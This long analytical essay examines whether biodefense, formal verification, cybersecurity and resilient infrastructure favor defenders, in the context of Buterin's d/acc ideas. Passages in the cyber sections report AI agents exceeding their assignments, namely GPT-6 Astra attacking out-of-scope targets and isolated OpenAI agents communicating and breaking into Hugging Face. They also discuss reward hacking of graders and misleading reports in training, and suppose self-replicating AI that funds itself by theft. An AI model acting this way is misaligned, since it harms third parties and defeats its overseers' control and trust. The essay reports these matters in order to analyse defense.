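In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, filtered air slows the spread of the virus. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how such measures could work together.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect *R*₀ others. Clean air prevents a proportion *a* of these infections. A proportion *c* of infected people take precautions, which reduce the infections they would still cause by a proportion *e*. Each case then leads to this many new ones:

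*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *ce*)

Let *R*₀ be 3 and let clean air halve transmission, which brings the number down to 1.5. If 60 percent of infected people reduce their onward transmission by 70 percent, the total falls by another 42 percent:

*R* = 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87

Because each case now leads to fewer than one new case, the outbreak shrinks. After twelve rounds of infection, new cases per round have fallen from 100 to about 19. The defenders do not have to stop every infection, which is an advantage over defending a border, where an attacking army needs only one gap.

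Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

| *R*₀ | Reduction from clean air | Infected people who take precautions | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 50% | 42% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 8% | 60% | 1.60 |
| 6 | 50% | 60% | 1.74 |
| 12 | 50% | 60% | 3.48 |

In the second row, which uses the participation rate from the English schools, the outbreak grows slowly. At least 48 percent of infected people have to take precautions if *R*₀ is 3, and at least 95 percent if it is 6. The last row is close to measles, which causes about 12 to 18 new infections per case among people without immunity.

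The third row uses the best estimate from the trial in English care homes. Even the most favorable end of its confidence interval, a 36 percent reduction, would leave 1.11 new infections per case. This comparison is rough, because frail residents who need close care may benefit less from clean air than office workers. But no trial has yet shown a reduction close to the 50 percent that the example assumes.

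If people cause half of their infections before they know they are ill, precautions can affect only the other half, and the value in the first row rises from 0.87 to about 1.19.

Defenses that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it. With *R*₀ at 3 and no protection, one case leads to about 530,000 new cases in the twelfth round of infection. If clean air halves transmission and no other measures are taken, it leads to about 130. At five days per round, twelve rounds take two months. Vaccine makers would still be at work then, and the country would face a local outbreak instead of a national disaster.

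### Whether biology favors attackers

Attackers arguably have the advantage because they need to release a contagious disease only once, after which it spreads on its own, while defenders have to equip and maintain millions of rooms in advance. New vaccines take months, and an attacker could choose a disease that existing ones don't prevent.

Retaliation is also a weak deterrent when nobody knows whom to punish. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI didn't publicly name its suspect until 2008, after he had killed himself. Scientists who reviewed the laboratory evidence later concluded that it could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from. A contagious disease would be even harder to trace because investigators might not be able to tell whether anyone had released it on purpose.

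Contagious diseases are poor weapons for an attacker who wants to gain something. They spread across borders, so they may also kill the attacker's own people. They are also hard to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, failed to cause mass casualties, and then turned to nerve gas.

AI could weaken this protection by giving people skills that would otherwise take years to learn. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled the steps for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of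 the time, with certain safety filters turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, so AI gave no visible advantage on the trial's main measure. With so few successes, though, the trial could not have ruled out a doubling of the success rate. In an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

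Some of the difficulty arose because the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most design work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and no published trial seems to have repeated the test with models from 2026. The result is reassuring about what novices could do with AI in mid-2025, but weak evidence about what they can do now.

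It also leaves out people who already have the skills. Lerner and colleagues cite an estimate that, within years, tens of thousands of people could be able to create especially dangerous pathogens. If that is even roughly right, the number of capable people matters less than how many of them want to cause a pandemic. Defenders cannot count on none of them wanting to, so the attacker seems to have the advantage for now. Far-UVC is the current technology most likely to change this, if cleaning the air with it also reduces infections.

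### What biodefense selects against

Biodefense most directly reduces what a group can gain by threatening an attack. Suppose a group threatens a city with a disease that would do $10 billion of damage, and the city thinks there is a 1% chance that the group can carry out the threat. The city could justify paying up to $100 million, ignoring the risk of encouraging other groups. If clean air and fast tests would limit the damage to $1 billion, that maximum falls to $10 million, and fewer groups would find the threat worth preparing.

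People who want mass death for its own sake are harder to discourage, because they don't need to gain anything else from an attack. Biodefense may make them choose another weapon. Its main value against them is that more people survive an attack.

Selection also depends on who pays for defense in years without an attack. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a care home about £10,275 over five years. For a home with 35 residents, this is a modest sum, roughly £59 per resident a year. But if filters don't prevent ordinary infections, peaceful agents who buy them get nothing back until somebody attacks. Shoubridge and colleagues calculate that cutting infections by 9 percent, the best estimate from their ultraviolet trial, would prevent 92 infections a year per 1,000 residents. A technology that reliably did this might pay for itself, in which case its owners would grow faster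 even if no attack ever came.

A secret vaccine could have the same drawback as a missile shield, because a state that vaccinated only its own population would have less reason to fear that a disease it released would spread back across the border. Buterin's insistence on open designs helps because other countries could make the same vaccine if they learned of the danger in time.

Most aggression, however, doesn't involve disease. An air filter doesn't protect against an army that wants a neighbor's oilfields or a gang that steals money through computers. Better medicine has even helped conquerors. Malaria and other diseases killed so many Europeans in West Africa that for centuries most of them stayed near the coast. In the nineteenth century, quinine kept more European soldiers and officials alive, and the historian Daniel Headrick counts it among the technologies that made Europe's conquest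 of Africa possible. Quinine did much less for West Africans, many of whom already had some resistance to malaria.

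## Formal verification and computer security

Theft through computers resembles the aggression in the growth model more closely than disease does, because the thief gains the victim's money, data or computing power. Computers also allow a stronger defense than air filters, which remove some of the germs in a room. A mathematical proof about a program can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. Buterin's confidence in computer security depends largely on such proofs becoming easy to produce.

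### Proving a withdrawal safe

Suppose a bank wants to be sure that its software never lets an account fall below zero. The programmer first writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what has to be true. A common form gives a condition that holds before the program runs, then the program, then a condition that must hold afterward:

{ *balance* ≥ 0 } withdraw(*amount*) { *balance* ≥ 0 }

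This means that if the balance is at least zero before a withdrawal, it is at least zero afterward. The program itself has two lines:

```
if amount <= balance:
    balance = balance - amount
```

The proof considers the two things that can happen:

1. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the program subtracts it, which leaves zero or more.
2. If the amount is larger than the balance, the program does nothing. The balance was at least zero before, so it still is.

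There is no third possibility, so the proof covers every balance and every amount, which no amount of testing could do.

The programmer then writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, and a proof checker compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. If the programmer had typed "balance + 1" instead of "balance" in the first line, the first case would show only that the new balance is at least −1. The checker would reject the proof, and the failed step would point to the mistake. The Computing Research Association's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) notes that the core of a checker tends to be small, so experts can inspect it closely. This means nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is very useful when the writer is an AI model that makes mistakes.

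But this program is not secure. A thief can ask to withdraw −$100. That is less than her balance, so the program subtracts −$100, which adds $100 to her account. Her balance is still above zero, so the program meets its specification. The programmer forgot to require that withdrawals be positive, and no checker could have detected the omission.

### Verified software under attack

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts seL4 at 8,700 lines of C code plus about 600 lines of assembly, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines for each line of C. The original proof took about 20 person-years and shows that the C code does what its specification requires, which rules out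 crashes and undefined behavior. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), later proofs established that the kernel also protects the confidentiality and integrity of data.

DARPA tested this kind of software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of an uncrewed helicopter, the Little Bird, on seL4. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers control of one part of the helicopter's computer and six weeks to break into the rest, but they never reached the flight controls.

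Much of the helicopter's software was unverified. The kernel kept it in separate compartments, so that a flaw in one did not expose the others. Nobody will ever verify most of the world's old code, but a verified kernel can still limit the damage from a break-in.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, provide another test. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs over three years. In CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof, they found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover.

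These systems are small, however. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, and at seL4's original rate, verifying it would take almost 70,000 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because Linux's developers did not design it to be easy to verify.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing formal proofs is an unusually good task for AI because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. An AI model can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof.

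Success rates have risen quickly. In an earlier test, GPT-4 proved about 27 percent of 340 theorems from the seL4 project. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, which an organization can run on its own computers. It proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were not in its training data. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested models on proofs about systems software written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 92 percent of 460 tasks whose human proofs rely on intermediate results, and 87 percent in a harder setting. No model could prove 37 of the tasks in the normal setting.

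Writing the program as well as the proof is harder for AI, and success depends greatly on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models succeeded on 82.2 percent of such tasks in Dafny, where verification is relatively easy, but on 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. In Verus, the author must account for the limited size of numbers in a real computer, a limit the withdrawal proof ignored.

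In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Without human help, Claude proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about the safety of Rust's standard libraries. A single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days. Earlier AI systems for Coq had proved between 12 and 48 percent of the theorems they attempted, mostly about simpler programs.

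The model received one lemma, read the relevant files and wrote a complete proof. If Coq rejected it, the model received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. Coq lets a user mark a lemma as "admitted" without proving it, or add the desired conclusion as an assumption, so Kan and colleagues' software blocked both. It also checked that the model had not deleted or altered the lemma it was supposed to prove.

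The perfect score probably overstates what AI can do with new software. Experts had already proved these lemmas in Iris, a public library, so the model may have seen many of the proofs in training. They had also decided which lemmas were worth proving, which somebody has to do first for a new program. Kan and colleagues also tested 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated from Coq into Lean, and the model proved all of them, but it could have known the Coq versions.

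The available cost figures are low. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that breaks a program's proof into separate obligations. The AI costs for its two stages together averaged about $0.48 per obligation on one benchmark and $1.20 on a more complex one. At the higher rate, attempting 100,000 obligations would cost $120,000, less than many companies pay one experienced programmer for a year. But an attempt may fail, and then an expert has to find out whether the proof is too difficult for the system or the program is wrong. The hard obligations also account for much of the spending. In the second stage, the median cost per obligation on the more complex benchmark was $0.37, while the average was $1.03.

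Companies are already trying to sell AI-based software verification. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that Anthropic, OpenAI and startups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence hope to verify software with Lean, and that AI might do in hours or days what takes experts years. He adds that success in mathematics may not carry over to software, because mathematicians have agreed on their rules for centuries, while most applications have no exact statement of what they should do.

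### What a proof leaves out

The main problem, which the negative withdrawal shows on a small scale, is that a proof establishes only what its specification covers. Buterin himself emphasizes this. "Secure" can mean protected against forged messages, stolen keys, server takeovers and much else, and he warns that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important.

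According to *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, a Turkish news report, Buterin expects formal verification to help most with messaging protocols, cryptography and isolated environments for running untrusted programs. A specification of what these should do can be much shorter than the code. For a messaging protocol, "Only the recipient can read the message" is a good start. He concedes that the specification for a user interface might be as long as the program, and could then contain as many mistakes.

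Code outside the proof can also fail. MEXC, summarizing an essay by Buterin, describes a verified program that crashed because unverified code around it mishandled a decryption error. Developers used to verify only the parts they considered critical, because proofs were laborious. Buterin now wants them to verify whole programs, which would remove this kind of failure but require many more specifications.

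Hardware can also undermine the security of verified software. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring a chip's electricity use, even if the encryption program has no errors. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in most modern processors that let one program read another's data. A proof that assumes the processor keeps programs' data separate doesn't protect against these flaws.

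Attackers can also defeat a verified system by deceiving the people who use it. A caller might persuade a bank clerk to transfer money to a criminal, even if every line of the software works correctly. Better software might make such deception more common, since thieves would have fewer other ways to steal.

### What AI attackers can do

Attackers need only one way into a system, not a specification, and AI has become very good at finding ways in. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found flaws in code that runs in the major operating systems and browsers. One flaw, in a widely used open-source program, was 27 years old. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, recalls telling one of the program's original developers about it, who responded with silence. Ben Buchanan, the other guest and an adviser to Anthropic, called Mythos by far the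 best automated system for finding such flaws.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) is skeptical of Anthropic's reasons, pointing out that the model is expensive to run and that hints of great power help a company's valuation. But the essay accepts that the danger is real and not limited to Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, had comparable abilities, and the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

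The institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. In one test, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, starting with a search for weak points. In April 2026, the institute reported that Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no staff watching for intruders, so the result is better evidence about neglected networks than about well-guarded ones. In September, the institute reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

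Real systems have also been compromised, as in the Hugging Face break-in described earlier, which happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages.

### Where the balance is heading

In September 2026, Buterin replied to Liron Shapira, an investor who had given even odds that Bitcoin would lose at least half its value within two years, partly because AI would undermine its security. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes Buterin as calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring once people get their shit together". He argued that if AI can prove famous mathematical theorems, it can also prove that even a very complicated program is secure.

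In a post reproduced by Crowdfund Insider, Vitalik Buterin says he is "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term" but sees the transition as the main problem. Faridi's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions* reports a more urgent speech from November, in which he argued that AI is overturning old assumptions, such as that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws.

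*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, also argues for long-term optimism. Finding a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, because once a defender repairs the code, no attacker can exploit that flaw again. This agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that thorough searching for flaws eventually favors defense. But developers keep writing new code, and a repair protects only those who install it.

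*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side and concludes that the subject is too varied for a single answer. Two of the arguments, that attackers need only one success and that they must get past every defense, sound contradictory but can both be true. An attacker can fail thousands of times and try again, but a single attempt may have to get through a password, a firewall and an alarm system.

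#### Many attacks against many defenses

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) turns those two arguments into a formula. An attacker has to get through *n* defenses one after another. Each takes time *τ* to overcome, while the defenders may detect the attacker at rate *λ*. The product *λτ* measures the defenders' relative speed. If it equals 1, defenders take as long on average to detect an attacker as the attacker takes to get through one defense.

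The chance of getting through one defense undetected is e^(−*λτ*), which is about 37 percent when *λτ* is 1. The chance of getting through all of them is e^(−*λτn*). If there are *N* separate attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*L* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*λτn*))^*N*

Here is what happens to a network with ten defenses as conditions change:

| Relative speed, *λτ* | Defenses, *n* | Attacks, *N* | Chance of a breach, *L* |
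|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 17 | 1,000,000 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.4% |

The network is fairly safe against a thousand attacks. A million attacks would almost certainly breach it, but seven more defenses would make it about as safe as before. Each added defense reduces every attack's chance of success by the same proportion, so protection grows exponentially with the number of defenses. This is the most encouraging result for d/acc, because the most obvious way AI helps attackers is by letting them launch vast numbers of attacks.

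Relative speed is more worrying, because if attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't, the network needs twice as many defenses. If both speed up by the same factor, *λτ* stays the same, and attackers gain only by fitting more attacks into each year. Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack, because network speed still limits how fast files can be stolen. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords.

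The formula assumes that the defenses fail independently. Suppose one attack in a million finds an administrator's password that opens everything. A million attacks then have a 63 percent chance of finding it, however many other defenses there are. Verified kernels like seL4 are valuable partly because they keep one failure from causing the next, which brings the defenses closer to the independence the formula assumes.

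Attackers may also learn from failure. If each defense stops only the first attempt to break it, 17 defenses give way after 34 attempts instead of withstanding a million. Lohn shows that defenders can still cope if each attempt carries some risk of detection and they repair everything after catching an intruder. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5 percent of attempts. The chance that anyone gets through is under 5 percent. If defenders detect 10 percent of attempts, the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

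#### Organizations that upgrade slowly

Many organizations have far fewer than 15 independent defenses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ few security staff and install security updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

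Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been fairly rational. Skilled hackers are scarce, partly because software companies pay well for the same skills, so most companies with weak security are never attacked. AI changes this by making attacks cheaper, even if the companies themselves stay the same. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 10 percent chance of extracting a $5,000 ransom, for an expected gain of $500. If the attack takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth attempting. If an AI agent can do it for $50, it becomes profitable, and the clinic would have to reduce the chance of success below 1 percent to make it unprofitable again.

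In the growth model, this lowers *a*, the resources an attack uses up. If *V* is 10 and defense uses no resources, reducing *a* from 2 to 0.5 lowers the break-even success rate from 20 percent to 5 percent. Defenders then have to cut the attackers' success rate by three quarters to keep them at break-even.

Even companies that install security updates promptly may be too slow. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to turn that knowledge into working attacks much sooner. If an attack takes a day to develop, a company that installs the update after two weeks is exposed for 13 days. Murphy and Stone think many organizations will spend more on security only after serious losses.

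They and Buterin disagree less than they seem to, because he is describing what defenders could achieve with the best tools and they are describing what most organizations will probably do. His optimism seems justified for a browser or a messaging program, where one company can verify the code and deliver it automatically to millions of people, but their pessimism does for a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. For the next few years, their view will probably better predict how much thieves can steal.

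### Which thieves would decline

Proofs have a great advantage for selection because copying them uses almost no resources. An air filter protects one room and needs replacing. A $5 million proof for a program that runs on a million devices costs $5 per device, and less as more people use the program. Developers have to update the proof when they change the program, but *d*, the growth that peaceful agents give up for defense, could still be very small.

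Criminal gangs that live on ransoms and stolen money would lose income. However, attackers choose their victims, whereas in the growth model they meet them at random. If most companies become secure, a gang can concentrate on those that haven't, and its chance of success may hardly change. The remaining victims can support fewer gangs, but a few could survive for a long time on companies that are slow to upgrade.

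Many people in these gangs are probably conditional aggressors, who could take legitimate software jobs when theft stops paying and return to crime if it pays again.

Government spies are harder to select against, because taxes pay their salaries whether or not they steal anything. A government might close an agency that fails for years, or it might double its budget and hire people to bribe insiders.

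Selection would work fastest on AI systems that copy themselves and pay for their computing power by theft, taking months instead of the centuries it might take among states. No such population is known to exist, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest improvement in defense could nearly wipe one out. Suppose that each month a copy needs $100 of computing power and launches 1,000 attacks, one of which succeeds and brings in $150. Each copy can then support 1.5 copies the next month, and 100 copies become about 13,000 within a year. If better software halves the success rate, each copy earns an average of $75 a month, and 100 copies shrink to about three over the same period.

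Such a system could avoid this outcome by earning money honestly. If it remained willing to steal, it would be a conditional aggressor, and secure software would have selected only for the ability to do useful work. It could also switch to deceiving people, which proofs about software do not prevent.

OpenAI supplied the computing power for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they did not depend on theft to keep running. Selection among such agents takes place mainly in training, where developers strengthen whatever behavior earns a high score. If breaking into a grading system raises the score, training can make break-ins more likely. An isolated environment with a verified boundary would deny agents that reward. Training may be where secure software could do most to change what AI systems are disposed to do, since developers are still shaping them then. Such software would not stop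 agents from misleading a grader by permitted means, such as writing a report that makes poor work look good.

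## Resilient infrastructure and decentralized systems

Air filters and verified programs make attacks less likely to succeed. Resilience is the ability to keep working when an attack succeeds anyway. For example, if criminals get past a hospital's security and erase its records, the hospital can restore them by the next day if it has good backups.

### How survival makes attacks less valuable

In the growth model used earlier, defense lowers *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, and resilience can lower *V*, the attacker's gain if it does.

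Suppose a gang has a 10 percent chance of locking a company out of its own computers, and each attempt costs the gang $5,000. The company loses $10,000 a day while locked out and needs 30 days to rebuild its systems, so it would pay up to $300,000 to get back in. An attempt is therefore worth up to $30,000 on average. If backups let the company recover in one day, it would pay at most $10,000, and an attempt would be worth at most $1,000. The gang would then lose money on average, even though its chance of breaking in is unchanged. Without faster recovery, the company would have to cut that chance below 1.7 percent to make attempts unprofitable.

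Backups work against ransomware because the gang gains only what the victim will pay to end the harm. They don't help if the gang copies the company's files and threatens to publish them. Resilience also does little against ordinary theft, since a thief keeps the money however well the victim recovers. It should therefore reduce the gains from extortion, and from bombing meant to force a surrender, more than the gains from robbery.

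### Ukraine's power supply

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power stations is a severe test of resilience. *The Blast Radius Principle*, an essay about the war, proposes that in a long war an enemy will eventually destroy any asset whose loss is worth more than the weapon that can reach it. Shooting the weapons down can be ruinously expensive. The essay puts a Patriot interceptor at $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone at $35,000, so a defender who stops every drone may spend over a hundred times as much as the attacker.

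In the first winter of strikes, Ukraine repaired what Russia hit and opened more than 10,000 heated public spaces. Russia then shifted its strikes from transmission equipment, which crews could replace within weeks, to power stations, which take years to rebuild. In April 2024, missiles destroyed the 1,800-megawatt Trypilska station in under an hour. After losing two thirds of its generating capacity, Ukraine began to replace large stations with small ones. By late 2025, its heating sector ran more than 180 gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity, typically 5 to 40 megawatts each. Households and businesses had installed nearly 1,500 megawatts of rooftop solar panels by early 2024.

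To see why size matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker gains $50,000 worth of advantage from each megawatt it disables and that a cruise missile costs $2 million.

| Target | Capacity | Value of destroying it |
|---|---|---|
| Large power station | 1,800 MW | $90 million |
| Small gas unit | 20 MW | $1 million |
| Panels on one roof | 0.01 MW | $500 |

The missile is worth firing at the station but not at the gas unit. A $35,000 drone is worth sending at anything above 0.7 megawatts if it can get through, so the gas unit becomes a target. Only the rooftop panels are too small to be worth attacking with either weapon. As weapons get cheaper, defenders have to divide their equipment into smaller pieces.

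Solar panels produce far less than their yearly average in December, when Ukrainians need heat most. Batteries help with small loads. A Tesla Powerwall, which some Ukrainian hospitals installed, stores 13.5 kilowatt-hours, enough to run 500 watts of lighting and communications for 27 hours, but a 5-kilowatt heater for less than three. The gas units work in winter, but they need fuel, and Russia attacked Ukraine's gas production heavily in October 2025.

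Ukraine also received a lot of aid, worth about twice its annual economic output over four years, according to a reader's comment on the essay. Russia kept up its strikes even though they did not force a surrender. Resilience seems to have reduced what Russia gained without persuading it to stop, which is how a reckless aggressor behaves in the growth model.

Expense would determine whether countries keep such systems in peacetime. A hundred small turbines are less efficient than one large station, and German industry, which dispersed its aircraft factories during the Second World War, concentrated again afterward. Solar panels are more promising because they earn money even if nobody attacks, so the cost of defense, *d*, could be close to zero or negative for their owners.

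### A satellite network with one owner

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. Ukraine soon came to rely on Starlink, which is owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink has thousands of satellites, so destroying a few would barely affect it. Ukrainians use it when both fiber and mobile networks fail.

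But the network has one owner. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* cites three unnamed people who told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage around Beryslav, a town in the Kherson region that Ukrainian troops were trying to surround. According to Brovko in the Ukrainian outlet Babel, engineers turned off at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones and artillery. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations (The Asian Age, 2025). Ukraine did not surround the Russian troops, though it later retook the town.

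SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, and its sources are anonymous, so the episode is uncertain. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to fear that the war would turn nuclear. If so, Musk may have meant to prevent something worse. But an army lost its communications during an operation because of a decision it had no part in and could not appeal.

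A single owner can also disrupt a network by accident. In July 2025, a failure in Starlink's internal software interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. But central control also has benefits. In early 2026, it let SpaceX block terminals that Russian forces were using without permission, whereas a network that nobody controlled would have kept serving both armies.

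Buterin has faced criticism for praising Starlink as a liberating technology. *Vitalik Buterin defends Ethereum’s neutrality amid calls for political engagement* reports that he replied in March 2026 that he wanted "ten more orgs" to build similar systems, ideally open-source and able to work together. If each of three networks had a 5 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, and they failed independently, all three would be unavailable only once in 8,000 times. Networks whose owners answer to the same government would be more likely to fail together.

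The price of building a rival to Starlink is a bigger obstacle. Amazon committed more than $10 billion to its network of about 3,200 satellites, and few organizations can spend that much. Blockchain Commons, which works on digital identity, uses a stricter standard than Buterin and argues that neither Starlink nor the encrypted messenger Signal qualifies as a sanctuary technology. Signal's code is open, but one organization runs its servers.

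### Food after trade collapses

Buterin expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly and that hunger could kill more than 5 billion within two years. This supports his view that most deaths would come after the attacks themselves. But they modeled soot that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, as well as a halt in international trade. A town that made its own tractors and fertilizer would still have little to harvest, so it would need stored food or crops that tolerate cold.

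Local supplies would help more in a disaster that destroyed industry without changing the climate. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that losing industry worldwide would reduce crop yields by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, and by 35 to 48 percent once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticide.

Even a 40 percent loss of crops would not necessarily cause mass starvation. Of every 100 calories that farmers grow, people eat about 55 directly and get about another 4 from animals that eat crops. The rest goes to biofuel or is lost in feeding the animals. If yields fell by 40 percent and people ate everything that remained, they would have about as many calories as now. But people would have to move the grain from farms to cities, and from exporting countries to importing ones, after the machinery that normally moves it had stopped.

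Cuba went through a milder version when the Soviet bloc collapsed and the country lost roughly three quarters of its imports within a few years. Average intake fell from about 2,900 calories a day to under 1,900, and adults lost about 5.5 kilograms. Some 50,000 people developed nerve damage, which doctors linked to poor nutrition. Cuba avoided a famine partly because residents grew food in city gardens and partly because the state rationed food.

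Dispersed food can also be hard to steal. James C. Scott observed that many hill peoples of Zomia grew root crops, which can stay in the ground until the owner wants them. A tax collector or a raiding army had to find the fields and dig, so this kind of resilience also reduced how much an aggressor could take.

### How Ethereum avoids single points of failure

Ethereum is a useful test because its designers wanted a system that no owner could switch off. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the record and check new transactions. Validators, who deposit at least 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), vote on which transactions to add. A batch of transactions becomes final once validators with two thirds of all deposits have voted for it. To finalize a conflicting version, validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to vote for both versions, and the protocol would then destroy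 part or all of their deposits.

An attacker with a third of the deposited ether could stop new transactions from becoming final. If honest validators have deposited 36 million ether, roughly the total in late 2025, the attacker would need to deposit another 18 million. At $2,700 each, these would cost almost $49 billion, and buying that many would raise the price further.

A software bug could do the same damage for nothing. Ethereum therefore has several clients, which are programs that follow the same rules but come from separate teams. Adrian, in *Ethereum Client-Diversität*, explains the thresholds, which follow from the two-thirds rule:

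| Validators using a faulty client | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20% | The other 80% finalize transactions as usual |
| 40% | The other 60% are too few, so nothing becomes final |
| 70% | The faulty client can finalize a wrong record |

In December 2025, a bug in the Ethereum client Prysm cut participation to about 75 percent of validators. Transactions kept becoming final because the other clients still worked, but participation was only about eight percentage points above the level required for finality. In May 2023, two clients had struggled at once, and finality stopped twice, first for about 25 minutes and then for over an hour. The chain still accepted transactions and recovered without a centrally coordinated restart.

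Nobody knows exactly how large the margin is today. Adrian compares three trackers from September 2026. Teku was the largest client for validators' votes in two of them, with 99.83 percent and 53.86 percent, and Lighthouse was the largest in the third, with 51.32 percent. The highest figure comes from a classifier that its developers have abandoned, but the other two trackers also differ on which client is largest. If either is right, one client is far above the one-third threshold.

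Separate clients can also share weaknesses. In 2026, the Ethereum Foundation used AI agents to find a flaw in gossipsub, the system nodes use to pass messages to each other. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash validators remotely, according to Assodigitale's *Ethereum, l'AI trova una falla che poteva mandare offline i validatori*. Developers have fixed it. Faridi (2026) reports in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* that developers also fixed flaws in the client Besu that could have made nodes unstable.

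Maintaining several clients means repeating much work. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) says that Teku's team alone receives about 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year and that AI has sharply increased the number. Many reports may be wrong. BTC-ECHO's *KI entdeckt kritische Sicherheitslücke im Ethereum-Netzwerk* quotes a Foundation developer who found that sorting real flaws from convincing false alarms took much more work than finding them.

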